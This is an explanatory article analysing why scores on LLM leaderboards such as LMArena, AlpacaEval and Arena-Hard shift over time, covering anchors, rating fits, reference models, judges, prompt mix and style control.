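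Arena fits a separate list for each category of prompt, and it held Mixtral at 1114 on category lists too, however well Mixtral did on those prompts. Another Mistral model, Mistral Large, scored 1178 on one category list and 1170 on another, so it led Mixtral by 64 points in the first category and 56 in the second. Its answers were not necessarily better in the first category. If Mixtral was very weak there, Mistral Large could also have done worse there than in the second.

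Readers can still make this mistake with category scores. On Arena's list for software and IT services of 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 1549 points, compared with 1527 on the overall list. But its lead is smaller on the software list, at 1 point compared with 7 overall.

The current software doesn't determine the overall level of the ratings either. Arena now computes all its leaderboards with a package called Arena-Rank. The example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* documentation runs a plain Bradley–Terry fit on 140,000 public votes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with 1124 points. The same model had 1449 on the February 2026 list.

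### Whether stronger newcomers take points from older models

Many people believe that an old model's Arena score must fall as better models arrive. mayerwin's website, *Arena AI Model ELO History*, plots the score of each company's highest-rated model over time and presents downward trends as signs that companies have quietly weakened their models. In the Hacker News thread where mayerwin announced the site, several readers replied that such a decline proves nothing. One argued that because new models are better on average, an existing model is mathematically guaranteed to lose points.

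That was true of Arena's original method, in which a strong new model took points from the other models, as underrated new players do in chess. It is also true of a batch fit that re-centres the ratings on a fixed average.

A batch fit with a fixed anchor can leave a model's score unchanged when a stronger model arrives, even though the first model now wins less often. Suppose model A is the anchor at 1114, and model B wins 64% of its votes against A, which puts B at 1214. A stronger model C then arrives and beats B 76% of the time and A 85% of the time. If B meets A and C equally often, its overall win rate falls from 64% to 44%. Its score stays at 1214 because C's results against both models fit a score of about 1414, and a model at 1214 is expected to lose to such an opponent 76% of the time.

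B's score does move if C's results don't fit together in this way. Suppose C beats A only 76% of the time, the same as it beats B. Judged by these votes, C is 200 points above A and also 200 points above B, although B is 100 points above A. No three scores can satisfy all of this, so the fit has to compromise. Write b and c for the number of points by which B and C exceed A, and E(x) for the expected score of a model with a lead of x points. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the best fit matches the win totals of B and C:

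E(b) + E(b − c) = 0.64 + 0.24

E(c) + E(c − b) = 0.76 + 0.76

The solution is b ≈ 72 and c ≈ 238. B's rating therefore drops 28 points, from 1214 to 1186, although neither B nor its results against A have changed. The fit now predicts that B beats A 60% of the time, but the actual figure is 64%.

Adding C can also raise B's rating. If C beats A 92% of the time, more often than its results against B would suggest, B gains 25 points.

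| C's win rate against A | B's score after C arrives | C's score |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 1186 | 1352 |
| 85% | 1214 | 1414 |
| 92% | 1239 | 1472 |

(C beats B 76% of the time in every row.)

So the popular claim is false whenever one strength per model predicts the results of all pairings. Otherwise, a new model can raise or lower older scores. The effect also depends on which models are compared. If C is never compared with A, B stays at 1214 whatever the results between B and C, because the fit can match the A-B and B-C gaps exactly.

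Arena's recent lists are mostly consistent with this. On the list of 22 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 1517 points. Gemini 4 Carbon entered about 10 points above it within a week, and Claude Fable 5.2 joined near the top in November. If strong newcomers took points from the others, Argon should have dropped, but on 22 November it had 1520. Of eight leading models with scores on both dates, six rose and two fell, all by less than 4 points. A reader in mayerwin's thread noticed that the other companies' scores also didn't drop when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared on the chart in June 2025.

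On one category list, however, scores seem to have fallen together. After Arena stopped fixing Mixtral's score there at 1114, Mixtral had 1052 points on one version of the list and 1044 on what seems to be a later one. Mistral Large and Mistral Medium also fell by 8 points, and the gaps between the three models stayed the same to within a point. Re-centring would produce this pattern when stronger models join, so the popular claim may well be right about some of the smaller lists.

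### Score histories of long-lived models

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test case because it entered at the top and many strong models have arrived since. On 11 February 2026, its thinking version, which Arena now labels "High", scored 1505 ± 10 from 3,679 votes, according to Cherry AI's copy of Arena's list. On 28 May it scored 1502 ± 4 from 34,186 votes, according to another copy, DataLearner's *Text Generation Arena 文本生成模型排行榜* (2026). On Arena's own list of 22 November it scored 1503. Its score barely changed over those nine months, though it fell from first place to seventh.

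The version without thinking fell from 1503 ± 9 to 1496, which is within the original margin of error. A small fall like this is expected as a leading model's early luck averages out.

The November list has 123 more models than the February list, and most of the added models rank in the upper half. If Arena had kept the average score of all listed models constant, the older models would have lost tens of points. Opus 4.6 lost 2 points, so Arena must set the level of scores on its overall list in some other way.

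Scores lower on the leaderboard seem equally steady. Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model that joined in May, has 1305 points on the November list. It appears to sit directly between Mistral's Magistral Medium, above it, and Google's Gemma 3 4B, below it, which had 1305 and 1303 points in February. If scores had generally fallen since then, Magistral would be below Granite, and if they had generally risen, Gemma would be above it.

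The order of the oldest models has hardly changed either. GPT-4's June version has 109 models below it, Mixtral has 67 and LLaMA-13B has one, the same numbers as in February. But Arena no longer collects votes on most of these models, so their scores rest on almost the same data as before and would stay about the same even if today's voters judged them quite differently. Opus 4.6's steady score is stronger evidence because the model received most of its votes after February.

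Over longer periods, the published scores are much less stable. LLaMA-13B's weights did not change, but its score was 932 on Arena's first list in May 2023, 800 when it served as the anchor, and 973 in February 2026. Arena's scores have been steady for months at a time under one set of rules, but not across changes of method and anchor.

### Models that change behind one name

The premise that models are fixed was more convincing in 2023, when the team had the weights of most models, than it is now. On Cherry AI's copy of the February 2026 list, the top 16 models are all proprietary, and the highest-ranked model with public weights is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at 17th. For the models that people most want to compare, Arena sends prompts to a company's servers and has to trust that the same name still refers to the same model.

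The same name can refer to different models over time. OpenAI's service switched automatically from the March to the June version of GPT-4 on 27 June 2023. In March 2026 Arena had to add a date to the name of an older version of xAI's image generator, because the plain name now referred to a newer one. This can happen even when a model's weights are public. The February 2026 list gives vicuna-13b the licence of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. The vicuna-13b that led Arena's first list in May 2023 cannot have been based on Llama 2, so the name seems to cover at least two models.

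A model's scores can also depend on which company runs it. In September 2025 Arena listed versions of the image generator Seedream 4 hosted on fal.ai as separate models because of differences in hosting. In August 2026 it changed the scores of two other image generators to reflect the developer's own service instead of fal.ai.

Chess-engine rating lists face a similar problem. Groups such as CCRL, CEGT and the Swedish association SSDF rate chess programs by playing them against each other, and each version of a program is as fixed as a model's weights. But the same version plays better on a faster computer or with more time per move, so a rating applies to a version running under particular conditions. Arena's labels "High" and "Max" similarly specify how much reasoning a model may use, but they can't show other changes on a company's servers.

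The clearest recent case is Claude Fable 5, which Arena added to several leaderboards in June 2026. On 12 July, Arena recalculated the model's scores on the code, vision, document and search boards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It left the text board out of the recalculation. Arena gave no reason for the change, but the model or its settings may have changed, or something may have gone wrong with the June votes. Fable 5's June and August scores on the code board are therefore based on completely different votes.

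Without such a step, a batch fit hides changes in a hosted model. Opus 4.6 had 34,186 votes by late May. Suppose Anthropic had made it 50 points weaker the next day. Its published score would have fallen by only about 5 points after 3,400 new votes, roughly its margin of error, and by about 25 after 34,000. An Elo rating would have reflected the change much sooner.

A steady score is therefore weak evidence that a hosted model has stayed the same, and so is a falling score as evidence that a company has made its model worse. The chart by mayerwin always follows a company's highest-rated model, so it tends to pick models whose ratings at launch were too high by chance, and the later correction looks like a decline. In the thread, an OpenAI employee denied that the company switches to compressed versions of its models when demand is high, though he said it often adjusts its products.

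Models with public weights are a better check because they can't get worse. If their scores fall along with those of hosted models, the cause is in the ratings. If only the hosted models' scores fall, the companies running them may have changed something. Between December 2023 and February 2026, the scores of nine open models rose by an average of 89 points, while the three hosted versions of GPT-4 with scores on both dates rose by 86, 96 and 123 points. This gives no sign that OpenAI weakened them, but the comparison is rough because Arena changed its scoring rules in between.

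A direct test, suggested by a reader in mayerwin's thread, would compare votes on the same two models in different months and exclude newcomers. This requires individual votes with their dates, but the public dataset that Arena released to document its history contains the published leaderboards. Another option is whole-history rating, which bryanyzhu describes as a fit to all past results that accounts for when each game was played. It can give a competitor different strengths at different times. He considers it unnecessary for language models because their abilities are stable after training. That is true of the weights, but the service offered under a model's name can change.

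## What happens when the reference model or judge changes

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard store the reference model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, so every new model is compared with the same answers even if a company later changes the model behind the reference model's name. Scores stay comparable until the maintainers replace the reference model, the judge or the prompts. Both leaderboards have had at least one of these changes.

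### The ceiling on win rates

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. Its first version, from 2023, used GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as the reference. According to AlpacaEval's PyPI page, GPT-4 itself won 95.3% of its comparisons with the reference, Anthropic's Claude won 88.4% and ChatGPT won 86.1%.

GPT-4 beat text-davinci-003 95.3% of the time, losing on only about 38 prompts. A model rated 100 Elo-style points above GPT-4 would beat GPT-4 64% of the time. It should beat text-davinci-003 97.3% of the time, losing on about 22 prompts. This large improvement would therefore appear as a difference of only about 16 prompts, or 2 percentage points. A rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to about 92 Elo-style points, compared with about 14 for a rise from 50% to 52%.

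Errors grow in the same way when percentages are converted to Elo-style points. The PyPI page lists a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for Vicuna-13B, which scored 70.4%. In Elo-style points, GPT-4 has the larger error, about 27 compared with about 13 for Vicuna.

Imperfect judging lowers the maximum score further. If the verdict is effectively a coin toss on 5% of prompts, no model can score above 97.5%. An ageing reference model therefore makes progress among strong models hard to see, and it magnifies the noise in their scores when these are converted to Elo-style points.

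### AlpacaEval's new reference model

AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model sometime between November 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, and March 2024. GPT-4 Turbo also became the judge. The score now averages the judge's probability of preferring each answer instead of counting wins.

Scores fell steeply, although no model had become worse. GPT-4 went from 95.3% to 23.6%, and Alpaca-7B, a small Stanford model, from 26.5% to 2.6%.

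Under the Bradley–Terry model, a stronger reference should lower every model's score by the same number of points, namely the new reference model's lead over the old one. The conversion also works directly on win rates. If model m wins a share q of comparisons against the old reference and the new reference wins a share r, then m's odds of beating the new reference are

[q / (1 − q)] ÷ [r / (1 − r)]

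For example, if q is 90% and r is 75%, the odds are 9 ÷ 3, or 3 to 1, which is a win rate of 75%.

We can test this with three models that have scores on both versions of AlpacaEval. Each model's two scores imply a value for GPT-4 Turbo's lead over text-davinci-003, and the three values should agree.

| Model | Against text-davinci-003 | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Implied lead of GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
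| GPT-4 | 95.3% (+523 points) | 23.6% (−204 points) | 727 points |
| Vicuna-13B | 70.4% (+151) | 5.8% (−484) | 635 points |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5% (−177) | 2.6% (−629) | 452 points |

The two values, 727 and 452, differ by far more than sampling error can explain, which is at most about 40 points for each. Using the lead implied by GPT-4 to convert Alpaca-7B's old score would have predicted a win rate of 0.5%, when the actual rate was 2.6%.

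The scale shifted and shrank between the two versions. GPT-4's lead over Alpaca-7B fell from 700 points to 425. The reference, the judge and the scoring all changed together, so we can't tell from these scores which of them was responsible. A floor on win rates probably contributed, since random verdicts on 5% of prompts would keep even the worst model's win rate at 2.5%.

The new reference left a wider range of win rates for distinguishing strong models and a narrower one for weak models. On the March 2024 leaderboard, the five lowest-ranked models all had raw win rates between 1.8% and 3.5%.

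### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval soon changed its scores again, this time without changing the reference model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what each win rate would be if a model's answers were as long as the reference model's. They fitted the judge's preferences with

P(m wins) = logistic[ θm − θb + φ tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψm − ψb) γx ]

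Here θm − θb is the general difference in strength between model m and the reference b. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict for model m. The last term lets the gap between the models vary with the difficulty of prompt x. Setting ΔL to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

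Adjusting for length made the score harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The score's rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length control created a second scale under the name AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 has a win rate of 38.1% with length control and 23.6% without it, so it trails GPT-4 Turbo by either 84 or 204 Elo points on the same answers and verdicts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 ranks 20 places higher with length control.

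The method helps comparison over time because it fits each model separately and keeps the estimates of prompt difficulty fixed, so adding a model leaves all earlier scores unchanged. Dubois and colleagues also use the fitted terms to predict what the leaderboard would look like with any other model as the reference. Those predictions account for differences between prompts, but they assume that the result of comparing two models can be inferred from how each compares with a third.

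### Arena-Hard's second version

Arena-Hard changed even more at once. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, v0.1, which was released in April 2024 and used 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The reference model was the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, saw each pair of answers in both orders and rated its preference on a five-step scale. By November 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 92.0%, according to a copy of the project's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*.

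Version 2.0 appears to have followed in spring 2025, based on the file history of LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*. It has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The new reference model is o3-mini, which scores exactly 50 in Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*.

On the same list, DeepSeek R1 scores 57.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scores 44. On v0.1, Google's much smaller Gemma 2 27B scored 57.5 and Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.0. Anyone who overlooked the version number would conclude that R1 was no better than Gemma 2 and that Alibaba's models had become much worse.

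Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appear in both versions. Their v0.1 scores give a rough idea of how far a score should fall, if o1-mini is used as a substitute for o3-mini. Qwen2.5-72B's score of 78.0% against GPT-4 becomes 24% against o1-mini, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet goes from 85.2% to 33%.

This estimate depends on the scoring rule. Arena-Hard also publishes scores with style control, which lower o1-mini to 79.3% and raise Claude to 86.4%, giving Claude an expected win rate of 62% against o1-mini. The same stored answers therefore put Claude well behind the stand-in reference without style control and well ahead of it with style control, so no single conversion between versions can be right for both sets of scores.

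### When preferences are not transitive

Carrying a score over also requires preferences to be transitive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by comparing every pair of 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. They showed the judge each pair of answers twice in each order.

For four sets of three models, Xu and colleagues counted the prompts on which the three pairwise verdicts contradicted one another. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the share was 4% to 8%, and it was highest when all three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 21% to 23%. Most of these contradictions involved near-ties, defined as preferences between 47.5% and 52.5%. With near-ties excluded, the share was less than 3% for both judges.

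Some of the inconsistency came from the order of the answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, order affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts. But GPT-4 Turbo occasionally gave contradictory judgments even when order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that it applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are close in quality.

Averaging over all 805 prompts removed the cycles in which three models beat one another in a circle, except for one that appeared when the judge saw each pair only once, in random order. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude. It won 72%, a difference of about 33 Elo points.

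These inconsistencies were enough to change the rankings. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61% of ranks on average. Exact agreement is a strict measure, because when one model moves up several places, the rank of every model it passes also changes.

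Comparing all pairs of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model gave a ranking somewhat closer to Arena's. With length control, the AlpacaEval and Arena rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.821, a correlation based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. Comparing all pairs raised it to 0.863, which means that about 13 of 190 pairs were in a different order from Arena's instead of 17. Non-transitivity therefore seems to have only a modest effect on the overall order for well-run comparisons on AlpacaEval.

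### Which reference model ranks others best

A poor choice of reference can distort the ranking more. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts to compare the ranking from each of 22 reference models with a ranking based on all pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Gemma 3 27B was the best reference. Its tau of 0.957 means that the two rankings ordered about 5 of the 231 pairs differently. That number rose to about 21 when o3 was the reference, and to about 20 with the much weaker Llama 4 Maverick.

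Models in the middle of the ranking make better references because more prompts help separate the other models. On average, two models' results against the reference differed on 61% of prompts when the reference was o3-mini and on 45% when it was o3. By this measure, o3-mini was the best reference of the 22 models, so version 2.0 had a good reference for the models of 2025.

Even so, 750 prompts are too few to tell close competitors apart. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results differ, a standard test needs 617 such prompts to detect the difference reliably. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that getting those 617 takes 1,012 prompts in total with o3-mini as the reference and 1,372 with o3.

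The best reference also changes as models improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend updating the reference to suit the models being compared, which makes sense for ranking current models. But when measuring progress over several years, replacing o3-mini would start a new scale, and keeping it would eventually push the best models' scores towards the ceiling.

### Why a new judge means a new scale

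A new judge can change every score even if the answers and the reference stay the same. Dubois and colleagues gave the same AlpacaEval answers to three judges, with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference throughout.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus's win rate | Mistral Large's | GPT-4's (June version) | GPT-3.5 Turbo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
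| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but the rating gaps differed widely. GPT-3.5 Turbo trailed the reference by 249 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 279 with Claude and 156 with Mistral Large. A judge that often fails to separate two answers, or picks the worse one, compresses the scale just as random votes would on Arena.

The table also shows signs of self-preference. GPT-4 Turbo, which was made by neither Anthropic nor Mistral, put Claude 3 Opus 58 points above Mistral Large. With Claude as judge, that lead doubled to 116 points, and with Mistral Large as judge, it shrank to 14. In this small comparison, self-preference changed the gaps but not the order. Claude still rated GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Mistral Large rated both of the others above itself.

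On Arena-Hard v0.1, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than Arena's voters did, and Anthropic's models lower. Combining its judgments with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the bias. The bias may also extend to other companies' models, since, according to AlpacaEval's website, a judge may favour models trained on the judge's own outputs.

Other judges changed the order much more. The rank correlation with Arena was 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo, but 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 for Llama 3 70B. Combining Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo raised the correlation to 0.965.

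The choice of reference may matter as much as the choice of judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Kendall's tau with Arena's ranking differed by 0.18 between the best and worst of five judges. With the judge fixed, it differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst references. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of the reference, because the best and worst of 22 options tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five. Both effects are small compared with the disagreement between automatic judges and people. Even when DeepSeek-V3 judged all pairs, its ranking ordered about 58 of the 231 pairs of models differently from Arena's.

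Elo-style points from a judge model do not mean the same as points on Arena. In December 2023, the June version of GPT-4 trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 64 points on Arena, which predicts that it would win 41% of votes between them. On AlpacaEval, it won 15.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, or 30.2% after adjusting for answer length. AlpacaEval used different prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo was judging its own answers.

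### When a single reference model is good enough

The main argument for a single reference is cost. Adding a model to a list of 20 takes one comparison per prompt instead of 20, and Li and colleagues put the price of testing a model on Arena-Hard v0.1 at about $20. Xu and colleagues offer a compromise that compares the new model with opponents close to its estimated strength, which takes about five opponents for a list of that size.

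Results are also easy to reproduce. For AlpacaEval, the testing toolkit EvalScope still defaults to the GPT-4 Turbo reference answers and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as judge. A new model can therefore get a score on the 2024 scale as long as OpenAI keeps that judge available. The toolkit does not support length control, so its results are comparable only with the raw win rates. A judge with public weights would remove the dependence on OpenAI.

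The leaderboards also store other models' answers, so a new judge can re-score old models that nobody can run any more. Publishing both sets of scores would show how much the change of judge affected each model's score. New prompts are harder to handle because they require new answers from the old models.

A single reference model works best when the purpose of the test is to compare other models with it, for example to find out whether a new training method beats an existing one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend it for such cases, but advise comparing all pairs when there are only two or three models. For longer lists, scores from different dates are comparable if the reference answers, judge, prompts and scoring rule stay the same and the win rates are not too extreme. Sampling error in Elo-style points is only a quarter larger at an 80% win rate than at 50%, but almost three times as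 large at 97%.

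## What happens when prompts, voters and scoring rules change

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard keep their prompts fixed until the maintainers release a new version. On Arena, users write the prompts, so the mix of prompts changes a little every day. Suppose model X beats model Y on 70% of chat prompts and 40% of coding prompts. If 80% of the prompts are chat and the rest are coding, X wins 64% of the votes and leads by about 100 rating points. If the chat share falls to 40%, X wins 52% and leads by about 14 points, even though neither model has changed.

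The published gap would shrink more slowly than that, because Arena fits old and new votes together. After 100,000 votes under the first mix and 100,000 under the second, X would have won 58% of all votes and would lead by 56 points, which is correct for neither mix. The gaps within each category would stay the same, with X 147 points ahead on chat and 70 behind on coding.

### How Arena's prompt mix has changed

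Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tracked the languages of Arena's prompts from April 2023 to January 2025. English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50%, though elsewhere they give a smaller change, with non-English prompts rising from 23.9% to 43.5%. Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2% by January 2025. The shares of mathematics, coding and multi-turn conversations also grew.

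A change of this size can matter at the top of the leaderboard. If a model wins 50% of English votes and 60% of votes in other languages against a rival, its overall win rate rises from 52% to 55% when English falls from 80% to 50% of their votes. That adds 21 points to its lead, close to the 26 points that separated first and tenth place in November 2026.

The language mix seems to have settled since then. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025, slightly more than half the prompts were in English. Coding made up 26% of prompts and mathematics 7%. The shares of coding and hard prompts were higher than in earlier data, while those of instruction following, mathematics and creative writing were lower.

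Some of those changes came from a change in how prompts were labelled. Arena uses a language model to sort prompts into categories, and it had replaced Meta's Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3 for this. On a small test set, the old classifier found 89% of the instruction-following prompts, but only 57% of the prompts it gave that label belonged there. The new classifier found only 70% of them, but 89% of the prompts it labelled were correct. If the test set is representative, the old classifier would put the category's share at 1.57 times the true figure and the new one at 0.79 times. The switch alone would then halve the category's measured share, and LMArena attributes most of the drop to it. The same calculation for hard prompts gives a rise of about a fifth, even if users' prompts had not changed. For creative writing it gives no change, so that decline was probably real.

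Figures for 2026 are less detailed. On 22 November, Arena counted 3.1 million votes in its software and IT category, a third of all text votes. This share isn't comparable with the 26% for coding in 2025, because the category is defined by occupation and the count includes votes from the start of the site. But coding's share is probably still rising, since the comparisons that Arena began inserting into ordinary chats in 2026 contain more coding.

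### Follow-up votes and different voters

A new interface launched on 27 May 2025 also changed the test conditions by letting users continue a conversation after voting. When they do, Arena picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes in the 2025 data came from these follow-ups.

Counting the follow-ups lowered the scores of every Gemini model and of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini models' scores fell less when the earlier answer also came from a Gemini model, so part of the effect seems to come from models doing better when they continue text like their own. Anchoring one model's score can't remove a change that helps Claude and hurts Gemini, though LMArena wrote that anchoring Mixtral made the scores in its charts comparable across periods.

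Voters are harder to study than prompts because Arena knows little about them. The clearest change in who could vote was on its video leaderboards. When people voted through the chat service Discord, they could judge videos that someone else had requested. After the move to Arena's website, only the person who wrote the prompt could vote, and in March 2026 Arena merged the two kinds of vote into one category. People who wrote the prompt may well judge a video differently from people who didn't, because they know what they asked for.

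The best evidence for text comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu, who found that voters rejected both answers more often over time but did not change which model they preferred. This is reassuring about rankings up to August 2024. Arena expects some movement in scores when a model becomes public because, it says, prompts and votes may change. Since September 2025, it has labeled scores "preliminary" for models first tested anonymously, until enough votes arrive after release.

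### Repeated prompts

Many prompts on Arena are repeats. Singh and colleagues had access to the prompts that Arena sent to models from Cohere, the company where several of them worked. In 197,217 one-turn conversations between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates cut 20.14% of prompts on average, and 26.5% in March. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% if near-identical wording is included.

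Repetition makes the test slightly more stable from month to month, but it also lets developers prepare for it. Singh and colleagues measured how much developers could gain by training a small Cohere model on three mixtures of data and comparing each version with Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard prompts.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
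| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The improvement from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 204 Elo-style points, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see a danger of overfitting, but Arena data may simply be better training for open-ended questions, which MMLU doesn't test. Either way, a company that trains on last month's prompts can raise its score without a matching improvement elsewhere, and companies that start doing this later will appear to have improved later.

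### The two versions of GPT-4

The best-documented attempt to separate a change in a model from a change in its voters compared GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions, which scored 1201 and 1152. The 49-point gap means voters should prefer the March version 57% of the time. Some users had already complained that the June version was worse in certain areas.

Chiang and colleagues considered three explanations: a change in what Arena's users asked or how they voted, the lack of votes between the March version and newer models, and a real preference for the March version.

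GPT-3.5 also had March and June versions, so it offers a rough check on whether users had changed. If voters had become harsher in general after July, its June version should have scored lower too, but it scored 1112, against 1106 for the March version. A general change in voting therefore can't explain the difference between GPT-4's two versions, though a shift towards prompts on which only GPT-4's June version was weak still could.

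Evidence from outside Arena also indicated that GPT-4 had changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked to. The June version also answered fewer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code, but it did better on questions that require combining several facts. These results are consistent with a real preference for the March version, but a few narrow tasks aren't enough to establish which version Arena's voters would prefer overall.

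When Arena brought back the March version, it also compared that version directly with the June one. The March version's win rates held up in the first 1,000 new votes, but that many votes can only determine a win rate near 50% to within about 3 percentage points, or about 20 points on Arena's scale. The early result therefore could not distinguish a 49-point gap from one half that size.

Later votes suggest that the true gap was smaller. A leaderboard reproduced in Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* lists the March version at 1185, from 33,499 votes, and the June version at 1158, from 51,860. The gap had fallen from 49 points to 27, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 54% for the March version. The list dates from late March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus first took the lead, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot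 Arena* (2024).

Voters apparently did prefer the March version, but the gap shrank by nearly half once people were voting on both versions in the same months. Some of that drop may be sampling error. The rest would have come from differences in the users, prompts and opponents each version had in 2023. The remaining 27-point gap may still be too large, because the fit included votes from before the March version's return. On the list of 22 November 2026, the March version still ranks higher, at 307th against 318th.

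### Style control

Arena's largest change in how it scores votes is style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced it in 2024 to answer complaints that long, heavily formatted answers were winning votes regardless of content. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry fit:

P(A wins) = logistic( βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

Here βA and βB are the strengths of the two models. The z terms describe the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each z is (a − b) / (a + b), rescaled to a common scale, where a and b are the counts for the two answers. A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) therefore gives a much smaller z for answers of 500 and 520 tokens than for answers of 20 and 40. The fit estimates the four γ coefficients and the strengths together from the votes.

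Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, which makes one unit of the length term worth about 43 points on Arena's scale. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

The adjustment left ChatGPT-4o in first place but moved several models a long way. Ranks in the table can be shared.

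| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from adjusting for formatting than from adjusting for length, even though length generally influences voters more. Its answers seem to have been plainly formatted rather than short. On hard prompts, it rose from 14th to 7th, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

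*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by Chen, Chiang and colleagues in April 2025, added terms for emoji and tone to the fit. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the new terms, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. The coefficient for length was 0.238, almost the same as before, and LMArena also found the style coefficients fairly stable through mid-2025. This stability matters because if voters' taste for long answers had changed much, a fit with one length coefficient for all years would overcorrect some years and undercorrect others.

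Style control may remove more than the effect of style. LMSYS notes that its analysis is observational and that length can correlate with quality, for example when an answer to a reasoning question shows the steps. If newer models write longer answers because they explain more, style control removes some of their real improvement from the scores, but without it, a company could raise its score by padding answers.

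### Two histories from the same votes

Style control began as an optional view and later became the default, though the exact date is unclear. On 26 August 2025, Arena announced that its search leaderboard would default to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit because style had different effects there, which implies that the main lists already used style control. The switch probably happened before July 2025, since the changelog starts that month and has no entry for it.

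Default Arena scores from 2026 are adjusted for style, while those from early 2024 are not. This may partly explain why the June version of GPT-4 gained 39 points more between December 2023 and February 2026 than the change of anchor accounts for. The same model does better on AlpacaEval when length is controlled for, so style control probably raised its Arena score too.

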